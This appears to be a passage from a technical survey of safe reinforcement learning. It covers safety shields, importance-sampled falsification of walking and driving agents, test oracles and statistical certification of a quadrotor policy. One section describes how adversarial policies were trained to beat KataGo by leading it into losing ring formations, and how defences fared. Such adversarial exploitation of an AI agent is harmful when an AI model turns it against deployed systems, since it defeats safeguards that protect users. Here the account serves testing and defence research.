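Heck and colleagues describe shields that give up part of the ideal. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the actual path,

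Σₖ Pr(k) × [ risk of the choice at step k − lowest available risk at step k ]

where Pr(k) is the probability of reaching step k along this path, given the earlier choices. It allows a choice if this total stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. On the robot's route, this allowance is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The first shortcut uses 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

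The optimistic shield therefore catches risk that builds up along one path. In the two rooms, however, each trapdoor uses exactly the allowance (0.5 × 1 = 0.5), so the shield allows both and does not block policy C. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but some policies remain unsafe under it.

A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other paths, and it allows risk only after the policy has made enough safe choices. On the route, it blocks the first shortcut but allows the second if the robot took the first detour. In the two rooms, it blocks both trapdoors. The shield makes every policy safe, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it was hardly more permissive than a shield that allows no risk.

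A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the left trapdoor and blocks the right one, and another does the reverse. A third could let the agent use each trapdoor with a probability of up to one half. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these shields, so someone has to choose among them.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They work towards one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, a program calculates the total risk of the most dangerous policy the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. If the risk is within the limit, the program adds the permission to the shield. The order matters because earlier permissions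 leave less of the risk limit for later ones.

The agent can also produce the log while the shield is running, but the shield may then change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could start allowing the left trapdoor in runs that went left and the right trapdoor in runs that went right. Policy C would then fail every time, even though each version of the shield was safe.

The table shows results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here is a variant that compares risks by their difference, because the original blocks every risky action wherever a risk-free one exists.

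| Task and risk limit | No shield | No risk tolerated | δ-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Corridor with a pit, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.000, 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% |

The δ-shield either did nothing or blocked all risk, while the shields built from logs allowed almost exactly the permitted risk. But each permission in a shield built from logs applies to one exact history, so an agent that rarely repeats a history gains little. For a drone that moved at random, the shield built from a log was no more permissive than one that tolerated no risk. All these guarantees assume that the developers know every transition probability.

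### When the model is wrong

Developers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and an estimate that is slightly too low can make an otherwise safe shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield must then keep the total risk within the limit for the worst combination of probabilities in these ranges.

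The ranges can be wide. If a transition never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent range for its probability is about 0.37 percent. If the model has 1,000 transitions, all the ranges must be correct together, so each has to meet a stricter confidence level. This raises the upper end to about 1.1 percent.

This shield also gives the agent a budget for the total risk. With each action, the agent has to divide the remaining budget y among the possible next states, and the shield accepts the division v if

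max_P Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ y

where the maximum is over all the probabilities within the ranges. In the two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that policies under their shield are safe and, under some further conditions, that they can earn as much reward as any safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent has to commit itself about both rooms before it enters one.

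In experiments on six small tasks, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few, while the robust shields always met it. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the experiments. With few samples, the robust shields were so cautious that the agents earned less reward, and for one version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield.

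The guarantee holds only if the developers know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, because no number of samples can show that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also sampled every action in every state, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real machine. If the samples come from a simulator, the ranges describe the simulator, so the sim-to-real gap remains.

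### When there is no model

Some methods learn the shield along with the policy. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. At step t, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy takes over afterwards. If this probability is below a limit εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy acts.

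The step limits cannot add up to more than the total permitted risk. This avoids the flaw of the δ-shield but makes the shield more restrictive. If a total of 5 percent is split equally over 1,000 steps, each step may carry a risk of only 0.005 percent. In the two-room example, this shield would block both trapdoors, since each carries a risk of 100 percent once the agent is in the room.

The method can calculate the probabilities from a known model, from a model learned by counting transitions, or from risk estimates that it learns directly. Only a known model guarantees safety from the first episode. For the learned model, the agent must visit every combination of state and action a number of times proportional to

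(H / ε′)² |S| log(|A| |S| / δ)

where H is the number of steps within which a dangerous action reveals itself, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability that the check is wrong. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the first factor alone is 100 million. The shield can be wrong until then, so the agent may have to cause some of the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent.

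The results were better than this formula suggests. On a set of small tasks, both learned versions met the required safety level in almost all cases, and the shortfalls occurred mainly in the larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with a known model to ProbShield, a method in which the agent divides a risk budget among the next states. Their version earned more reward on all four tasks, and they attribute ProbShield's lower scores to the large number of ways to divide the budget. On one task, however, their version's measured safety was 95.1 percent, below the required 96 percent, which they explain as measurement error.

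### Large state spaces

The water tank has 602 game states, but adding features quickly makes a model unmanageable. The full model of a Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. Jansen and colleagues reduced this to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not safety. They then split the calculation into many models of about a million states each, treating each ghost separately and ignoring any too far away to matter within ten steps. The largest maze still took almost six hours on one processor core.

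Another way to save work is to shield only the critical places. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded a forklift at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift delivered everything without a collision in 16 percent of runs with no shield, 31 percent with two shielded crossings, and 71 percent with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

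Corsi and colleagues use verification to find where a policy needs a shield. In their method, verification-guided shielding, a sampling program first divides the policy's inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not. Marabou then tries to prove that each safe-looking region is safe, and any region with a counterexample is reclassified as unsafe. The method merges the unsafe regions into a compact description. During operation, the shield runs only when the input falls in one of these regions.

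Corsi and colleagues report that switching the shield off in regions verified as safe greatly reduces the overhead of checking every decision while preserving the guarantee. The method does not make the shield easier to build. The map of safe regions applies to only one network, so developers who retrain the policy have to verify the regions again before switching the shield off anywhere.

### Agents that depend on their shield

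An agent that trains with a shield may never learn to be safe without it. If the shield offers only safe actions, the agent never experiences the unsafe ones and has no reason to rate them badly. If the shield corrects actions and gives the rejected action its replacement's reward, the agent can learn to rate flooding the tank highly. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a correcting shield must stay active after training. This applies even if the agent receives penalties, since they do not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

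They do not consider this a problem, because the shield replaces every unsafe action. That is a fair reply as long as the shield works. If a sensor or the shield's computer fails, the machine must rely on a policy that nobody trained to be safe on its own. Flight-control engineers prepare for such failures with a fallback controller.

Developers can reduce the dependence during training. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a task policy can get stuck proposing rewarding but unsafe actions. They therefore give rejected actions a value of zero, the lowest possible value because their method requires nonnegative rewards.

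Developers can measure how much a policy depends on its shield by running it in simulation with the shield switched off. Counting the shield's interventions is not enough, because the count doesn't show how many of them prevented an accident. The policies in Corsi and colleagues' tests had trained without a shield and rarely collided on their own, so most interventions were not needed to prevent a collision. A policy trained with a shield could instead trigger few interventions, most of which prevent a serious accident.

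### What to validate before trusting a shield

Proving that a shield enforces its specification is easier than validating the proof's assumptions, which developers must also do, beginning with the specification itself. The tank's specification covers the water level and the valve but not the temperature, so a tank full of cold water satisfies it. The specification also does not require the agent to achieve anything. Jansen and colleagues suggest temporarily loosening a shield when an agent stops making progress, but this increases risk.

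The limits in the model need evidence too, just as the limit on how far the corridor robot slips does. If the real inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, a valve that opens at 93 litres can overfill the tank within three seconds. Measurements on a few ordinary days would not establish the inflow limit, because the water pressure might be highest at night.

The shield also has to identify the right state of the model. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes the function that does this, and an error in the function or in a sensor makes the shield look up the wrong entry. If the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 94, the shield allows the valve to open and the tank can reach 100. For their own grid worlds, they generate the model automatically from the environment's source code, so the two match and the user doesn't need to write the function. This can't be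 done for a physical tank, because it has no source code.

Finally, developers have to decide what happens when the real system does something the model rules out, such as gaining 3 litres in a second. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller then wins automatically, because it only has to be correct in environments that fit the model. The resulting shield allows every action from that point on. The shield already tracks the model's state, so the mismatch is easy to detect, but engineers have to add an alarm and a safe response themselves.

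## Searching simulations for rare failures in walking, driving and Go-playing agents

A falsification search needs only a simulator in which the policy can run, whereas shields and proofs need a model of the environment that a program can analyse. The search therefore works with large networks and complicated physics. It tries one situation after another until the policy fails. Choosing the situations is difficult because a good policy may fail so rarely that random situations never expose the fault, as happened with some of the ACAS Xu near-collisions.

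### Why random testing missed the falls

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied two simulated agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One controls a humanoid body and earns reward for standing. Each episode starts from a different standing pose, and the agent fails if the head drops below 70 centimetres. The other drives a car alone around a track whose shape changes every episode, and it fails if the car hits a wall.

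The humanoid agent trained for just under 300,000 episodes. Afterwards, a typical version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 percent chance of seeing no falls. Even with 300,000 episodes, more than the agent trained for, that chance would be 6.5 percent.

Random testing is also a poor way to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so a tester could not have ranked those 36. Picking the last version would not have been safe either, because the failure rate did not decrease steadily during training.

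A simple shortcut is to replay the starting poses that led to falls during training. Doing so typically found a fall after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents tested didn't fall from any of those poses, although it still fell from others.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

If testers knew how likely an agent was to fail from each starting situation, they could test the most dangerous ones first. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict this probability. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used records of earlier versions, which had failed more often. The network took as inputs the starting situation, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions, and learned to predict whether the episode would end in failure.

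To search for a fall, a program draws 10,000 random poses, runs the walking agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. For the driving agent, it draws 1,000 tracks each time. Predicting the risk takes almost no compute compared with simulating an episode.

The search uses the predicted probabilities only to rank the poses, so it would make the same choices if every prediction were ten times too high. But the method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations. If the finished agent has a fault that the earlier versions lacked, their records contain no examples of it.

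### Estimating the failure rate with importance sampling

A search that favours dangerous situations produces far more failures than ordinary use would. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n test episodes, the estimated failure rate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the episode's weight. If the test uses a situation 50 times too often, each failure there counts only a fiftieth as much. On average, each episode contributes

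Σₓ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × f(x) = Σₓ p(x) f(x)

which is the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average if someone repeated the whole test many times. This is true even with a poor predictor, provided that q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur and lead to a failure.

For example, suppose one start in a hundred is awkward, and the humanoid falls in 2 percent of awkward starts and never in the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. A tester uses awkward starts half the time, so each awkward start has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 starts are awkward and about 10 of them lead to a fall. The estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need about 50,000 episodes to produce 10 falls and reach the same precision.

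Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If two starts are equally common in ordinary use but one is 100 times as dangerous, the dangerous one should therefore be sampled ten times as often. To sample this way, their program draws a random start, keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise discards it without running the simulation.

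The table shows how many episodes each method needed. The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
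| Estimating the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

The speed-up is larger for searching than for estimating because a search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Including the time to train the predictor, the search found a crash 27 times faster and a fall 61 times faster than random testing.

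### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

Suppose that the humanoid also starts with crossed feet once in a thousand episodes and falls in half of those. This adds 0.0005 to the failure rate, for a total of 0.0007. The predictor wrongly rates these starts as low-risk, so the test uses them only once in 100,000 episodes.

A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.5 percent chance of including a fall from crossed feet. The other 99.5 percent of tests would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.0002, less than a third of the true rate. If a test did include such a fall, its weight would be 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100, and the estimate would jump to about 0.1, more than 140 times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over all tests, but that doesn't help a developer who runs only one. A thousand ordinary random episodes would have a 39 percent chance of including a fall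 from crossed feet.

If the test never uses crossed feet, the estimate settles at 0.0002 no matter how many episodes the tester runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on language models, calls this general problem under-coverage and notes that an estimate can collapse even when the test produces more failures than before. Finding many failures of a familiar kind can therefore give the tester false confidence.

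*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), also about language models, uses defensive sampling, which mixes the ordinary distribution into the test distribution. If a tenth of the episodes come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, a fall from crossed feet would then add at most 0.01 to the estimate. This limits the size of the error, but the overlooked failure would still be hard to find, because the test would have only about a 5 percent chance of including such a fall.

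Uesato and colleagues acknowledged the danger. They argued that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, and for the humanoid they chose a type of predictor that gives unfamiliar poses a higher risk. They also suggested running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the random-test result if it includes several failures. Their estimates were accurate, but they could confirm this only by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and a developer who could run that many would not need importance sampling.

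### Accelerated driving tests

Danger on the road often develops during the drive, when another car brakes or cuts in. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore applied importance sampling to the behaviour of the surrounding cars. These cars usually follow a model of ordinary driving based on recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

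The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios p/q for all the manoeuvres in it. If a cut-in has a probability of 0.001 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 in the test, it multiplies the weight by 0.002. Two such cut-ins multiply it by 0.000004.

Training this network was difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes the moments when no crash is close and joins up the remaining ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps failed to learn how to cause crashes.

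They first tested a simulated self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary traffic and once in 310 in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in adversarial traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

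Feng and colleagues also checked that the weighted results reproduced the right mix of crash types and speeds. The reported rates imply about 10,000 crashes in adversarial traffic but only about 37 in the 234 million ordinary drives, so this comparison is rough for the less common crash types.

They then tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on two test tracks. The surrounding cars were simulated, but the software responded to them as if they were on the track. Estimating the crash rate to the required precision took about 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. In ordinary traffic, each estimate would have taken more than 20 million drives.

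The test underestimated the crash rate when the network learned only from traffic it was controlling, even though the number of crashes rose during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

"Unbiased" here means that the weighted tests have the same average result as simulated ordinary traffic. The experiments varied the other vehicles and the roads but not the weather, so they could not reveal a fault that occurs only in heavy rain.

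### Deciding whether the policy is at fault

Some failures are unavoidable. If a test places a car one metre from a wall at high speed, the developer learns nothing about the policy from the crash. Testers therefore need a good test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a test has revealed a fault. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, a function that takes the record of a run and returns a pass or a fail. This function does not check whether the policy could have done better.

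*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It calls a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from it, whatever happens by chance. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy can still fail, so a state from which every policy could fail does not count as a bug.

Suppose the policy in the water tank from the shielding experiments closes the valve at 3 litres and the tank runs dry. The state at 3 litres is a bug because leaving the valve open would have been safe, but the states after the valve locked shut are not, because by then no policy could have guaranteed safety.

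Earlier states in the same run may also be bugs because they led to the mistake, even if the policy chose correctly in them. To locate the mistake, Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that can lead from a safe state to one that is not safe. Here, the fault is closing the valve at 3 litres.

Their program looks for such decisions in three stages:

1. It searches for a run that ends in failure. When an action has several possible outcomes, it favours those that bring the system closer to failure. This is a form of fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program generates large numbers of varied inputs to make another program fail.
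2. For the states in that run, it searches for another policy that avoids failure.
3. It works backwards from the failure and marks each decision that left the safe states.

The program found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and usually exactly one. Most checks took a fraction of a second. The program can also look for a safe policy that differs from the tested one in only one decision per run, which shows developers how small a repair could be. However, the method needs a model of every possible outcome, and Jain and colleagues tested it on puzzles, simple transport tasks and small control problems.

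In a detailed driving simulator, testers can check whether a crash was avoidable by running a second policy instead of searching exhaustively. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a crash only if a separately trained, robust policy succeeds from the same set-up. They discard a crash if both policies fail, although a better policy might have avoided it, so the check misses any weakness that the two policies share.

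Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs, and driving in the city simulator CARLA. MDPFuzz, which runs many tests quickly and steers them towards likely crashes, found the most crashes. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones, found more varied crashes. On the simpler tasks, random testing did better than many of the specialised methods, even though papers on new fuzzers often leave it out of their comparisons. Guided search was more important on the more complex tasks.

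### Adversaries against KataGo

The agents in these tests were good but imperfect. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. More search makes it stronger, and researchers measure the amount in visits, which are steps of the search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

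Wang and colleagues trained a second Go-playing network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read the network's weights. An adversary that always loses learns little, so it started against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. Uesato and colleagues had used weaker agents for a similar reason.

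The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. The adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, and 97.3 percent against the original. At 10 million visits, when KataGo can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent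 of 50 games.

Amateur players beat this adversary easily, so KataGo's losses to it are avoidable and count as KataGo's fault in the sense that Jain and colleagues use. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

These win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues did not weight the games by how often people play this way. Hardly anyone did before the attack was public. Afterwards, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players also copied it. An importance-sampled estimate of the failure rate based on earlier human games would have been out of date as soon as people learned the attack. Estimates for policies that drive among people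 could go out of date in the same way if others learn how to exploit those policies.

### How the defences fared

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

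In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had been trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of training that alternated between an adversary and a defended copy of KataGo. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's convolutional network was causing the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence.

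| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Further practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
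| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks are variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended networks did not transfer what they had learned from one variation to another. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

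The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a FAR.AI article, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won 4 percent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the network it attacked, so the defence had not yet reached that point.

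### Repairing a failure and testing again

KataGo's 2023 repair worked against the original adversary, but a new search against the repaired network showed that the weakness was still there. Replaying training failures similarly misled testers about one of the humanoid agents. Old counterexamples are useful for checking that a known fault has not returned, but testers also need to repeat the search after every repair.

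In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries to find failures took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power, so that the defender can learn from a wider range.

Robots show a similar pattern. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and a defender revised their programs over eight rounds on a driving robot and a humanoid. New attacks defeated earlier defences, later defences recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted to the end. Each robot had only one run, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

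A repair can also damage behaviour that was previously good. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small classification task. It compared two equally large training sets, one covering ten ordinary kinds of example and one difficult kind, and the other covering ten difficult kinds and one ordinary kind. The second set raised accuracy from 45.4 to 77.2 percent on the nine difficult kinds missing from the first, but lowered it from 92.4 to 70.8 percent on ordinary examples.

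For their robots, He and colleagues therefore keep the original policy and train a second one on situations that a failure predictor rates as risky. The predictor can also switch between the two policies during operation. Across walking and object-handling tasks, failure rates fell by 59 to 67 percent. Developers still have to test the policies and the switching together, since the predictor can cause a failure by selecting the wrong policy.

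Kang and colleagues also retrained policies on the crashes they found. Crashes from most fuzzing methods made the policy more robust, and the methods that found more varied crashes helped most. The researchers then ran the retrained policies on a separate set of 1,000 random situations to detect new faults.

### What an unsuccessful search means

Falsification cannot prove that a policy is safe, and KataGo shows how quickly a more capable search can find failures that an earlier one missed. Testers can use failure-free random tests to put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they can't do the same with a guided search that finds no failures unless they know how the cases it chose relate to ordinary use.

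*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines search with verification. The method builds a simplified graph of a policy's behaviour from recorded runs and checks the graph with a verification tool. If the tool finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recordings may lack important situations. The method then searches from the states with the highest estimated risk, favouring states that are rare in the recordings. On two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, it found more violations than the search methods used for comparison.

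They also offer a probabilistic guarantee that the combined method will uncover violations. The guarantee assumes that the graph covers everything the policy can reach, but they warn elsewhere that the graph may omit critical transitions. The search also reports a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, sometimes in a state that the program has altered artificially. Developers would have to replay the policy from a realistic starting point to find out whether it ever reaches that state and fails there.

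## Certifying a quadrotor policy by repeated simulation

Curcio and colleagues include random testing in training. Their program trains a policy, tests it on new random scenarios, adds each failure to the training scenarios and retrains. When the policy passes the test without a failure, the program enlarges the operating region and starts again. The developer ends up with a policy and a region in which it has passed the test.

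The method was tested on two systems, a cartpole and a quadrotor. The cartpole is a cart on a rail that has to balance a pole, and its state is described by four numbers. The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, and its state is described by 12 numbers, which give its position, orientation, speeds and rotation rates. Its policy sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second and has to fly the drone to a target and hover there. Among other limits, the drone's horizontal coordinates must stay between −4 and 4 metres, its speed in each direction below 5 metres per second, and its roll and pitch below about 86 degrees.

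### The training loop

1. Engineers choose a starting region. Here it is an ellipsoid, the set of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1, where the matrix P sets the length and direction of each axis. Curcio and colleagues calculated P from a linear approximation of the machine and a simple linear controller. A Lyapunov function proves that this controller keeps the approximate machine inside the region.
2. The program samples starting states from the region, keeps a representative few and pairs each with a random sequence of disturbances. Each pair is a scenario.
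3. It trains the policy with an evolution strategy. At each update, it creates pairs of altered networks by adding a random change to the parameters in one and subtracting the same change in the other. It runs them all in the hardest scenarios, scores them on reward and violations, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored better.
4. Once the policy satisfies the constraints in all the training scenarios, the program tests it in new ones. A run fails if the machine breaks a constraint or if its reward falls more than a small margin below the worst reward in the training scenarios.
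5. If any run fails, the program adds its scenario to the training set, retrains the policy in smaller steps and repeats the whole test.
6. If no run fails, the program lengthens one axis of the region and adapts the policy to the larger region. If it cannot find a policy that passes there, it goes back to the last one that did and stops lengthening that axis. It finishes when it can lengthen no axis further.

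The loop needs a limit on computing time because the test could in theory keep finding new failures forever. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) point this out in *SMC-ES*, which presents an earlier version of the loop with a fixed region. They took the alternation of design and testing from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, in which Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) designed a control system for an industrial model with 1,276 equations in a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

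### The certificate and the number of runs

The test is a form of statistical model checking, which simulates a system many times under random conditions, checks each run against the specification and draws a statistical conclusion. This method needs only a model that can run, uses little memory and is sometimes the only option for realistic systems, according to *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017).

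A policy that passes is certified to have a failure probability of at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses ε and δ.

The number of runs follows from these two choices. Suppose a policy fails with probability p, and p is greater than ε. It gets through N independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of passing such a policy within δ, the tester needs

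(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Grosu and Smolka used the same sample size in *Monte Carlo Model Checking* (2005) to check finite-state systems.

| Tolerated failure probability ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Failure-free runs needed |
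|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 95 percent | About 3 million |

Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1 percent, which is the least demanding row of the table. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 percent multiplies the number of runs by only 4.6, while reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten. Picchiami's *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* uses a simulation of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot that takes about seven seconds per run. Three million such runs would take about 250 days on one simulator, or half a day on 512.

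Neither the size of the network nor the number of state variables appears in the formula. This is the method's main advantage over proofs.

Showing that a failure probability is below a limit also takes far fewer runs than measuring it. At 95 percent confidence, 299 failure-free runs show that it is at most 1 percent, whereas the standard formula in Jegourel and colleagues requires 18,445 runs to estimate it to within one percentage point. A sharper formula reduces that number to 3,283 if the true probability is 5 percent, but the tester does not know the true probability beforehand. Some programs therefore use the results as they come in to determine when to stop.

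Insisting on no failures can reject good policies. A policy that fails in 0.2 percent of scenarios is five times better than the 1 percent limit requires, yet it has only a 40 percent chance of completing 459 runs without a failure. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, allow up to m failures if the number of runs is at least

N ≥ (1/ε) [ m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ)) ]

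If the test allows up to five failures, it needs 1,640 runs for the same certificate, and the good policy passes almost 90 percent of the time. The strict rule has some merit in a training loop, because the policy can learn from every failure.

### Results in simulation

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified starting region for Cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these ratios compare volumes, as the paper's stated objective suggests, they differ almost entirely because the quadrotor's region has twelve dimensions and Cartpole's has four. The fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224.04 are both about 1.57, so each axis grew by about 57 percent on average in both cases.

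The mathematical guarantee covers every state in the region for an unlimited time, but only for the linear controller and an approximate model of the quadrotor. The statistical certificate applies to the full simulation, over a limited time, and allows a failure rate of up to 1 percent. The simulation results do not include the linear controller, so it might also have passed the statistical test on a larger region.

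The learned baselines were four versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all trained with randomly varied physical properties. The table shows how often each policy broke a safety constraint.

| Method | Cartpole, starting region | Cartpole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, starting region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
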